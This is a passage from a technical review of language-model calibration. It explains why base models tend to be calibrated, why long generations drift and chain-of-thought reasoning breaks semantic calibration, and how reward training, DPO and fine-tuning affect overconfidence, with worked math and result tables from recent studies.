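Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model that never states a falsehood must be miscalibrated. They don't think this makes falsehoods inevitable for all language models, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the argument, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. It observes that developers already use post-training to reduce false statements, though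 this makes the models somewhat less calibrated.

### Drift over long passages

During training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates a long passage, it predicts most tokens from its own earlier output, which can differ from anything in the training text. Calibration on human text doesn't guarantee calibration on these new inputs.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) detected the resulting errors by comparing a model's log loss per token on human text with the entropy per token of the text it generates, which measures how uncertain the model is about its own next token. If the model matched human text perfectly, the two would be equal. For GPT-2, the log loss corresponded to a choice among 23.7 equally likely tokens, while the entropy of its long generations corresponded to 61.2. The entropy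 was also too high for the three other models the paper tested.

Small errors can have this effect because they accumulate. If each generated token has a 0.1% chance of sending the passage permanently off course, 63% of passages have gone off course after 1,000 tokens. Braverman and colleagues proved an upper limit on this drift, but the limit grows with the square root of the passage's length. For a model whose log loss is only 0.001 nats per token above the minimum, the limit at 1,000 tokens exceeds the largest possible entropy. They showed that no better general limit exists.

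A correction with a single parameter would remove the drift. It raises the probability of each complete passage to the power $1+\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\alpha = 0$, the slope of the log loss is

$$\text{log loss on human text} \;-\; \text{entropy of generated text},$$

which for GPT-2 is about −0.95 nats per token. Increasing $\alpha$ would therefore lower the loss, and Braverman and colleagues proved that the best $\alpha$ makes the two numbers equal. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible passage, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ passages of just ten tokens. Training leaves this gain because it isn't an easy one.

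The same difficulty limits the argument about $\delta$, because that correction also changes the probabilities of complete strings. A network can plausibly learn the correction for short answers, but the drift shows that training doesn't make every useful correction to long passages.

Making models larger has reduced the problem very little for ordinary prose. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models with up to 72 billion weights continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They estimate that making a model 100 times larger reduces the gap between entropy and log loss by about 75% for programs but only about 20% for articles and stories.

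Cao and colleagues propose that a model goes off course after generating a token it saw only once in training. Ordinary prose has so many rare words that more data adds new ones almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. Programs have fewer rare tokens. They caution that three datasets aren't enough to establish this explanation firmly.

Developers usually avoid the drift by suppressing unlikely tokens or lowering the temperature at each step. Cao and colleagues found that a lower temperature reduces the entropy but raises the log loss on human text. One would expect this if the base model is already calibrated token by token, because any change to the temperature then worsens its next-token forecasts. They prove that a correction could in principle remove the drift without raising the log loss, using predictions of how much entropy will follow each candidate token. But this is impractical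 because it would need a separate predictor for every step and every token in the vocabulary.

### Common in text but false

Next-token calibration means the model's probabilities match how often people write each token, and people are often wrong. Suppose 60% of the texts that ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon answer "yes", a common misconception. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% is calibrated on the next token, although the correct answer is always "no". Its expected log loss is 0.67 nats. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 1% is much closer to the truth, but its expected loss is 2.77 nats, so training would raise that probability toward 60%.

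Kalai and colleagues note that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which base models can reproduce. Base models still do well on multiple-choice tests, where researchers compare the forecasts with the correct answers, probably because text with lettered options comes mostly from exams and textbooks. The answer keys in these sources are mostly right, so predicting the text is nearly the same task as predicting the truth. Kadavath and colleagues even found good calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters.

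Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the six base models' written percentages in the table above were off by 17 to 52 points, while the same models' probabilities for the answer letters were off by 4 to 10 points. A model trained on text learns which number a writer would probably put there, but the log loss doesn't require that number to match how often the model's own answers are right.

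## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

Most questions people ask a language model have no lettered options, and the model can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured confidence by how often a model repeats an answer when asked the same question many times. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated by this measure, although nobody had trained them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this result with the equivalence between calibration and local optimality, and their explanation also predicts when calibration should fail.

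### Counting meanings instead of strings

Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" 40% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 30% of the time. It names Rome in 20% of replies and Berlin in the other 10%. Half of all replies start with "The", so the first token often doesn't reveal the city. The most likely complete string, "Paris", has a probability of only 40%, but the probability that the reply means Paris is 70%.

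In general, let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of the string $z$ as a reply to question $x$, and let $B$ be a rule that sorts replies into groups. The probability of group $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Grouping outputs by meaning turns the language model into a classifier whose labels are answers. The model's confidence on a question is the probability of the most probable group. The model is semantically calibrated if that group is the right answer for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

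There are too many possible strings to add up all their probabilities, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the sums by sampling 50 replies to each question. If 35 replies mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. A simple program extracted the final answer from short replies and from worked solutions. When the replies were full sentences, another language model reduced each one to its core answer. On trivia questions, that model also grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA".

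*Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* had already defined essentially the same measure and studied how the sampling temperature affects it. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Training with log loss gives a reason to expect calibration only at that temperature. A lower temperature makes replies more alike. If each answer is a single token, for example, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% into 91%, 7% and 2%.

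### Reweighting a whole group

The explanation has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof. It concerns a simple correction, which multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor $s$ and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. The factor may depend on the model's confidence $c$ but on nothing else. The new confidence is

$$c' = \frac{sc}{1-c+sc}.$$

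If a model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, multiplying the odds it assigns to its answers by 0.643 lowers its confidence on these questions to 60% and reduces its expected log loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model has perfect semantic calibration if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its expected log loss.

The result follows from splitting the loss into two terms. Divide the possible replies into two sets, the largest group and everything else. The probability of the reference reply is the probability that a reply falls in its set times the probability of the exact string within that set. Its log loss is therefore the log loss of a yes-or-no forecast, $c$, that the largest group is right, plus a loss for the exact string. The correction multiplies the probabilities of all strings in the group by the same factor,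 so it changes only the first term. This reduces the question to the earlier problem of relabeling a yes-or-no forecast, which can lower the loss only if the forecasts are miscalibrated.

They also proved an approximate version. If corrections of this kind can lower the loss by at most $g$ nats, the ECE of the model's confidence is at most $\sqrt{g/2}$. For the model that is right 60% of the time at 70% confidence, $g$ is 0.023 and the bound is 0.106, slightly above the actual ECE of 0.10.

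The theorem holds whatever the groups mean, even if $B$ sorts replies by their first letter or length. The explanation for why training would produce calibration for groups based on meaning has to come from the other two steps.

### What training would have to learn

The second step is the assumption that a base model has already made any correction it could easily have learned. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem about network size partly supports this, but nobody has proved that pretraining minimizes the loss as closely as the theorem requires.

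The third step asks when the correction is easy to learn. A language model can't change the probability of a complete reply directly, because it produces one token at a time. To say "Paris" less often, it has to adjust the first token, before the city appears. Let $g(z_i)$ be the chance that the finished reply will belong to the largest group if the next token is $z_i$. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability of each token is proportional to

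$$p(z_i)\,\big[1 + (s-1)\,g(z_i)\big].$$

In the example, lowering the share of "Paris" from 70% to 60% changes the first token as follows:

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in "Paris" | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 100% | 0.643 | 34.3% |
| "The" | 50% | 60% | 0.786 | 52.4% |
| "Rome" | 10% | 0% | 1 | 13.3% |

After "The capital of France is", the same rule lowers the probability of "Paris" from 60% to 49%. Together, the two changes bring the total share of Paris to 60%.

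The formula shows that the correction requires the network to estimate, at every token, how likely its own reply is to end up in the largest group. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, given these estimates, a small circuit added to the network can compute the rest of the correction. They did not prove that training would find such a circuit. They conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

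The conjecture covers only confidence in the top answer. Corrections for full calibration can depend on the whole list of answer probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues think there are far too many such corrections for a model to learn.

### Direct answers from base models

To test these ideas, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math problems), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for math only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

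Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a sentence. That the two styles gave similar results supports the idea that calibration depends on the meaning of the answer and not on its wording. The errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct are typical of the contrast with other settings. (The measure is SmoothECE with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05, which makes it roughly comparable to a binned ECE with 20 bins.)

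| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, short answer | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if nearly all 50 replies agree on an answer that is nearly always wrong. Values this extreme may partly reflect replies in an unexpected format. Qwen models in particular sometimes reasoned at length when the prompt called for a single word. For math problems, Nakkiran and colleagues discarded short-answer replies longer than about 15 characters.

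Across all the base models, accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated, and even models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated when answering directly. In the multiple-choice tests by Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were nearly always better calibrated. The lack of correlation is compatible with the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers, whether or not those answers are good. A small model that is often wrong can still spread its replies over many answers in the right proportions.

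Image classifiers vary much more in calibration than language models do, and Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point to lower the error rate, so their networks are no longer locally optimal on new data.

### Reasoning before answering

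Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. On both math sets, this made base models poorly calibrated. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the difficulty of the math can't explain the poor calibration.

The reasoning made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. For example, 20 solutions might reach the right answer while the other 30 make different mistakes and end with many different numbers. The confidence is then only 40%, even though the most common answer may be right on nearly all such problems.

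Correcting this would lower the log loss a great deal. If the largest group holds 40% of the probability and is always right, raising its share to nearly 100% reduces the loss by up to 0.92 nats per problem. But to make the correction, the model would have to predict its most common answer before starting to reason, and a model that could do that would hardly need to reason. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning helps because it lets a model reach answers it could not have produced at once, and that their mechanism for calibration stops working for the same reason.

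Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K too, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test reasoning on the two sets of factual questions, so all their evidence that reasoning breaks calibration comes from math.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture more directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, and sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K problem in each of the three styles. They then added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to each model and trained the adapter to output the model's final answer without any reasoning. The training targets were the base model's own answers, right or wrong, so this part of the test needed no answer key.

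They measured each adapter's success on 2,000 held-out problems by how far its log loss exceeded the entropy of the base model's answers. This excess is zero if the adapter predicts the frequency of every answer perfectly. As the theory predicts, models whose adapters had an excess close to zero were well calibrated, and those with a large excess had larger calibration errors.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 15 combinations of model and style. The excess was large in the chain-of-thought cases and in only one other, the smallest model replying in sentences. Any other difference between reasoning and answering directly could therefore produce much of the same correlation. The smallest model is the most informative case, because it was miscalibrated without reasoning and its adapter also had trouble predicting its answers. A stronger test would look for more cases like it,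 on other kinds of questions and in other model families.

### One family of Mistral models

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a loss that isn't proper. Most comparisons between base and post-trained models can't isolate the effect of the loss, because developers often combine several kinds of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared the base model Mistral-7B with two post-trained versions of it. Both had gone through the same supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes log loss on example replies. One had then also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred replies over rejected ones.

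The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, since only DPO uses a loss that isn't proper. But the comparison covers a single model family, and the DPO stage also added new training data, so the loss may not be the only cause. Nakkiran and colleagues widened their claim in the abstract of the paper's 2026 version, where they attribute miscalibration to instruction tuning in general instead of only reinforcement learning. The Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim, because the supervised model had been instruction-tuned too.

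### Which questions the theory covers

As with single tokens, the theory requires local optimality on each set of questions separately. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can achieve this if it can also identify the kind of question, because it can then learn a separate correction for each kind. Their four question sets are easy to tell apart, especially with five solved examples in each prompt.

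The argument also requires the right answers to resemble what usually follows such questions in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions, but they did not test this. The good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found on TruthfulQA was for lettered options, not free-form answers.

### Which confidence is calibrated

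The result applies to one way of reading a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models, five of which Nakkiran and colleagues had also used. Besides asking for percentages, they had the models rate answers to multiple-choice questions on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence. They converted the ratings to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and the ECEs were between 0.27 and 0.41. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast suggests a model can give its answers in nearly the right proportions and still describe its confidence badly. This doesn't contradict the theory, which makes no prediction about stated confidence.

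What the confidence is meant to predict also matters. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that one particular reply is right from the model's expected accuracy over all its replies to a question. The paper proves that the best confidence differs between the two unless the model always gives the same reply, is always right or is always wrong. In semantic calibration, the confidence instead predicts whether the most common answer is right.

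For the math problem where 20 of 50 solutions are correct, a random solution is correct 40% of the time. A confidence of 40% is therefore exactly right for someone who reads one solution, and far too low only for someone who takes a vote among all 50. With direct answers, the confidence can instead be right for the vote but too high for a single reply. If a model gives three answers with calibrated probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the most common answer is correct 70% of the time, but a random reply is correct only 54% of the time.

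Grouping can also introduce errors. If the grouping rule mistakenly splits 35 replies that mean Paris into groups of 20 and 15, the confidence drops from 70% to 40%. Merging different answers raises the confidence. Some questions, such as which book to read next, have no single right answer. For these, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing the model's spread of replies with a reference distribution, though the result depends on how one chooses that distribution.

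### The largest group in a small sample

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, found a bias in the sampling procedure. It uses the same replies to identify the largest group and to measure its share, so an answer that wins partly by luck gets too high a confidence. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one in a sample makes up about 56% of 50 replies on average, and about 62% of 10. They correct this by picking the answer with one half of the replies and measuring its share in the other half. This removes the upward bias, but the result can fall below the true probability of the model's most likely answer, because the answer picked from the first half is sometimes a different one.

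They tried both methods on five commercial models and three sets of questions. Using separate halves lowered the ECE in all 15 combinations, by 0.006 to 0.020. These reductions are small compared with the models' calibration errors, but about the size of the errors that Nakkiran and colleagues measured for base models answering directly. The bias pushes confidence up, so it can't explain why reasoning makes base models underconfident.

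### Tests on post-trained models in 2026

The largest follow-up seems to contradict the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks calibration. Müller and colleagues sampled 10 replies per prompt from instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven sets of questions, most of them scientific or mathematical. Replies averaged about 2,400 tokens on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Müller and colleagues concluded that agreement between replies remained well calibrated even after long reasoning, while the other three confidence measures they tried failed. They present this as extending the work of Nakkiran and colleagues, which they describe as limited to short answers, although that work had also tested chain-of-thought reasoning.

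Several differences may explain the disagreement. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this test because those models didn't understand the task well enough, so they didn't repeat the experiment in which reasoning made base models underconfident. For multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately and sorted the replies into "correct" and "incorrect". With only two groups, the right judgment needs more than half the replies to be the most common, whereas it could need fewer if the wrong replies were split among many groups. Their main summary measure is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be 1 even for a badly calibrated model whose accuracy was always half its confidence.

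Other results show agreement far above accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's replies to GPQA questions agreed 89% of the time on average, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time, for an ECE of 0.41. Among answers on which at least 80% of the replies agreed, accuracy was still only 52%.

Wang and colleagues found similar overconfidence in newer models. On SimpleQA, the ECE of agreement ranged from 0.17 for a small Gemini 3.1 model to 0.51 for Mistral Large, even with separate halves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its average agreement was about 84%. Its stated percentages were closer to its accuracy than its agreement was, but for the other four models, agreement was closer.

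Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA, so the questions alone don't make agreement misleading. But Wang and colleagues tested the commercial models only after post-training, so we can't tell from their results how well calibrated those models were before it.

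## How post-training makes language models overconfident

A base model only continues text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example replies, then training it with rewards for replies that people prefer or for answers that a program can check. Fine-tuning still minimizes log loss, but on a different and much smaller collection of text. Reward training doesn't minimize a proper loss for the truth of an answer, so a model can get the highest possible reward and still be badly overconfident.

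### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. It uses the probabilities that the model gave to the lettered options on part of MMLU. OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

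Post-training also improved the model's performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model was much better. Training a model to predict text rewards it for repeating what people often write, even when it is false, but people who rate replies can give popular falsehoods lower ratings.

The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training made calibration worse, and other developers have published few similar comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine newer reports and describe the GPT-4 report as an exception.

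### A reward for right answers

Suppose that on a certain kind of question a base model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, and that these answers are right 70% and 30% of the time. The model is calibrated. Its developer now samples replies and gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A model that keeps answering at its old rates earns $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ on average, while one that always gives the first answer earns 0.70. If $p$ is the probability of the first answer, the average reward is

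$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which keeps rising until $p = 1$. The best model under this reward is 100% confident in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

The average reward is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing one minus the probability given to the right answer, which was the first section's example of an improper loss.

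The two kinds of training also differ in where they stop. If $p$ is the sigmoid of a logit, log loss pushes the logit up by $0.7 - p$ on average, which is zero at 70%. The reward pushes it up by $0.4\,p(1-p)$, which is positive at every probability below 100%. This push weakens from 0.084 at 70% to 0.004 at 99%, but a popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), strengthens it. GRPO samples several replies to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. With large groups, the push becomes $0.4\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is ten times as strong as the original push at 99%.

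*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. The expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities of complete replies, so it can always be maximized by putting all the probability on a single reply. Other solutions can also maximize it, although the paper states otherwise. For example, if two differently worded replies are both sure to be right, any mixture of them earns the same reward. But no solution that maximizes the reward gives any probability to an answer that is less likely to be right than another, even if it is right 30% of the time.

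Certainty is appropriate on questions the model has learned to answer correctly every time. Overconfidence arises on questions where the model can't tell whether its best guess is right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration "does not emerge from a correctness reward" and needs its own training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

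### A penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the one they started with. Let $\pi_0(z)$ be the base model's probability for the reply $z$, $\pi(z)$ the trained model's, and $r(z)$ the reward. With a penalty of strength $b$, training maximizes

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) \;-\; b\sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. To find the best $\pi$, define

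$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes these probabilities sum to 1. Solving this definition for $r(z)$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$b\ln Z \;-\; b\sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi^*(z)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the base model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/b}$ and rescaled.

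With two answers, the odds of the one with the higher reward grow by a factor of $e^{d/b}$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. If $d = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the factor is 7.4, and a probability of 70% becomes about 95%. In the example with right and wrong answers, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, so $d$ is only 0.4.

| Penalty strength $b$ | 70% becomes, if rewards differ by 0.4 | 70% becomes, if rewards differ by 1 |
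|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 1 | 78% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 99.998% |

A stronger penalty limits the overconfidence but also how much the model can learn from the reward. If the model gives a probability of 95% to an answer that is right 70% of the time, lowering that probability to 70% would reduce the log loss by about 0.3 nats. The post-processing gap is therefore large even though training has reached its optimum, and more training wouldn't close it because training no longer minimizes log loss.

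In this simple case, post-training worsens only the calibration part of the loss. With a correctness reward, a higher base probability always leads to a higher trained probability, so the questions stay in the same order when ranked by confidence, and refinement doesn't change. Real post-training can also improve or worsen refinement.

### Rewards for what people prefer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model, and those scores reflect whatever raters tend to like. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were right. If "I'm 95% sure" scores one point more than "I'm 60% sure", the formula above multiplies the odds of the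 first wording by 7.4 at $b = 0.5$, regardless of how likely the answer is to be correct.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on the preferred answer and neglects others that might be right.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

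$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta$ is a number that the developer chooses. This is also a log loss. But as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out, the event it forecasts is which reply people prefer.

Suppose the model again starts at 70% and 30%, and people prefer the first answer in 70% of comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when the sigmoid equals 0.7, which requires the first answer's logit to rise by $0.85/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the probability of the first answer from 70% to 99.99%. The sigmoid is then a calibrated forecast of people's preferences, but the model is far too confident in the first answer.

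If the data contain only one judgment for each pair, a model that can fit every judgment can always lower its loss by widening the difference. No finite difference is best, just as no finite logit was best for the image classifiers that got every training image right. This may be part of why the Mistral model lost its calibration after DPO.

### Fine-tuning on example replies

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a strictly proper loss, so the earlier arguments still give reason to expect calibration on data like the fine-tuning examples. But developers usually train on a small set of examples several times, which can cause overfitting. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on 100,000 math questions and answers, using between 1 and 32 passes. Its accuracy on similar math problems improved until about the eighth pass. On other tasks, such as reading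 tables and predicting what a program does, accuracy peaked after two to four passes and then fell. These results show when overfitting begins but not how much it harms calibration. In an experiment that Kalai and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on new facts lowered the rate of falsehoods at first and raised it later.

Xie and colleagues compared three training methods on identical data. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each on seven tasks, including news classification, grade-school math and trivia. For tasks with fixed options, they took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The last column gives AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5.

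| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Only supervised fine-tuning produced good calibration, as one would expect from its loss. ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and AUROC barely changed under GRPO, so Xie and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their abstract that these methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mostly shows that more training with rewards or preferences didn't repair its calibration. The success of fine-tuning is also limited to tasks like those in its training data, which covered the same seven tasks as the evaluation and included questions about whether an answer was correct.

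The starting model was miscalibrated in the way that reward training should produce. Its confidence was near zero on questions it usually got wrong and jumped to nearly 100% once its accuracy passed a certain level, with little in between. This makes confidence thresholds almost useless. In one test, a system looked up documents for a trivia question whenever the model's confidence in its first answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

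### Six open models and their base versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six base models described earlier with their post-trained versions, again using the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with a prompt that looked like ordinary text, as for the base model, and once in the chat format, in which a user asks and an assistant replies.

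| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training added 13 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added about 3 more. Accuracy rose in every model, but so did the Brier score, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. Within each family, the larger model was better calibrated after post-training.

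The smaller Gemma model's calibration error of 0.42 is almost exactly the fraction of questions it got wrong, so it was nearly certain of every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their measure as covering all four options, but a model that is certain of every answer and right on 58% of questions would score only 0.21 on such a measure. The figures in the table, including those for base models, therefore seem to be calibration errors for the top answer alone.

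Some commercial models were nearly as extreme. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. If these probabilities are exactly 1.0, a single wrong answer makes the log loss infinite.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training. Ma and colleagues tracked a single run in which they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math problems that a program could check. During training, they sampled eight solutions to each problem from a 2024 math contest. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The model also became more accurate, but its overconfidence, measured as the ECE counting only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

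The rise in confidence is clear, but the amount of overconfidence is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of a reply's tokens. For 1,000 tokens at 99.9% each, that product is only 37%, so an average confidence of 0.88 for long solutions suggests that they used some per-token average instead. A per-token average measures how predictable the wording is, and there is no reason to expect it to equal the chance that the final answer is right.

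Qi and colleagues saw the same narrowing in the answers themselves. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem after different amounts of reinforcement learning. Among problems with at least one correct solution, the share of correct solutions kept growing. But the number of problems with any correct solution fell sharply after about four passes through the training problems. They concluded that the training "primarily sharpens confidence in already-correct outputs". The same sharpening would make the model more consistently wrong on problems where its usual answer is wrong.

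### Before, during and after reasoning

A model that reasons before answering has no single moment at which to measure its confidence, so Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured it throughout the reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained three versions of it on the same math problems. The first was trained to copy a stronger model's correct solutions. The second was trained using GRPO with a reward for right answers. The third was trained using on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

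Their confidence score rises as the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens. They checked whether the score, measured before the model started reasoning, was higher on problems that the model would go on to solve by majority vote. After the model had reasoned, they compared a vote among all the sampled solutions with a vote among the tenth with the highest confidence scores.

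| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained with rewards tended to be more confident on problems that it would fail. Its AUROC was even lower, 0.255, on the test with 500 problems than on the other three, which are small math contests. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of any model tested. On a 2024 contest, its confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong solutions at the start and began to differ once the model had committed to an approach.

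This makes sense because the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't require the first token's probability to reflect the difficulty of the problem. Supervised fine-tuning constrains every token, and the fine-tuned model stayed more confident in its right solutions than in its wrong ones for most of their length. Li and colleagues cut that model's token use to 30% and raised its accuracy on the 2024 contest from 19% to 27% by abandoning low-confidence solutions early. More strangely, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones toward the end.

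Li and colleagues measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, though they call this calibration. A model whose confidence is always between 95% and 99% can rank them perfectly and still be right only half the time. Reward training can therefore make confidence more useful for choosing among finished solutions but less accurate as an estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

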